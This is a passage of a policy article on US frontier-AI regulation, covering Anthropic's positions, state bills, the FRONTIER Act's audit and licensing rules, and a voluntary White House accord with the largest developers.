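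Amodei now says Anthropic will support mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and waiting periods to slow AI that improves itself. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reports that he also wants federal rules to mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. These measures would cost Anthropic a lot, and the bills it backs in the new Congress will show whether it is serious about them.

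### When industry practice becomes the law

The largest developers also influence the rules through their existing practices. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those that resembled existing industry practice became law. Several developers had published safety frameworks before any state required one. When legislators made frameworks compulsory, those companies had already done most of the work, while a newcomer had to do all of it.

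Mandatory outside evaluation has been harder to pass. New York legislators put it in the RAISE Act but removed it after fierce opposition. California legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version, while Illinois legislators kept it.

When a law copies existing practice, legislators know that companies can comply, because some already do. The law can also spread a good practice to developers that would never have adopted it on their own. But copying limits the law to what the leading companies find acceptable. CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator" and doubts that they are enough.

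A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks can even reward them for promising less. A developer that completes nine of the ten safety tests it promised has broken its framework, while one that promised only two and completed both has followed its framework despite doing much less testing.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. Developers must also explain in their frameworks how they use widely accepted industry practices, so the largest companies' habits would still influence what they write.

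In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to have the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards, and to let states add their own. Developers' proposals tend to be vaguest about the standards themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that an OpenAI proposal described pre-emption of state law in much more detail than how to measure danger, where to set the thresholds, or who would do the assessments.

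### Whether a good record should earn lighter rules

If large developers are more careful, a government might reward them with fewer inspections. That would give every company a reason to improve and free inspectors to focus on the worst cases.

For rare disasters, though, a clean record is weak evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful, with a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, or careless, with a 10% chance. A careful developer would get through five years without a catastrophe about 95% of the time, and a careless one 59% of the time. After five clean years, the chance that the developer is careful has risen only from 50% to 62%:

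0.99⁵ / (0.99⁵ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.62

The record also comes from older models. A developer that handled a weak model well may not be ready for one that can break into a hardened network.

Smaller incidents are more common and would give a regulator more data, but rewarding a low count would favour companies that hardly look for them.

It would be safer for laws to reward developers for things an outsider has checked, and to change how often inspectors come rather than whether they come. The FRONTIER Act has a version of this, in which the outside organisation assessing a very large developer decides how often to report, based on how severe the risks are and how fast they are changing, but must report at least every six months. The European Union's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already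 considered safe enough. Neither rule depends on the company's size or reputation.

### What outside auditors could verify

Auditors can most easily check whether a company did what it said it would. The FRONTIER Act gives auditors of large developers access to records, staff, systems and unredacted documents. They could find out whether a developer tested a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, who approved the release, and whether a safeguard was switched on. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for its contractors for 11 months. An auditor who compared the company's written policy with its system settings might have noticed much sooner.

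Judging whether the protection is good enough is much harder. For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A model that would bring $100 billion in benefits but could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. If one competent auditor estimates that chance at 0.1% and another at 5%, they will reach opposite verdicts, and nothing in the company's files can show which estimate is right.

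Auditors also need a reason to be strict. Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, the organisations that assess very large developers need a licence. They lose it if a model they approved turns out to lack adequate protection, unless they had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But the developer still chooses and pays its assessor, and an assessor that wants to keep a client may hesitate to give a bad verdict.

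### The White House accord

While Congress debates, the largest American companies are working under a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

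The accord avoids the dispute over thresholds by naming the companies. It covers the five largest developers, including xAI through SpaceX, whatever the size of their models. A small developer with a very capable model has no duties under it, and a new company would not be added automatically, however much it spent or however much compute it used for training.

The agreement is also voluntary, so it can't compel a company that changes its mind. The coalition had warned about this two weeks before the signing. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so they may start work before anyone has decided what the companies' controls must achieve.
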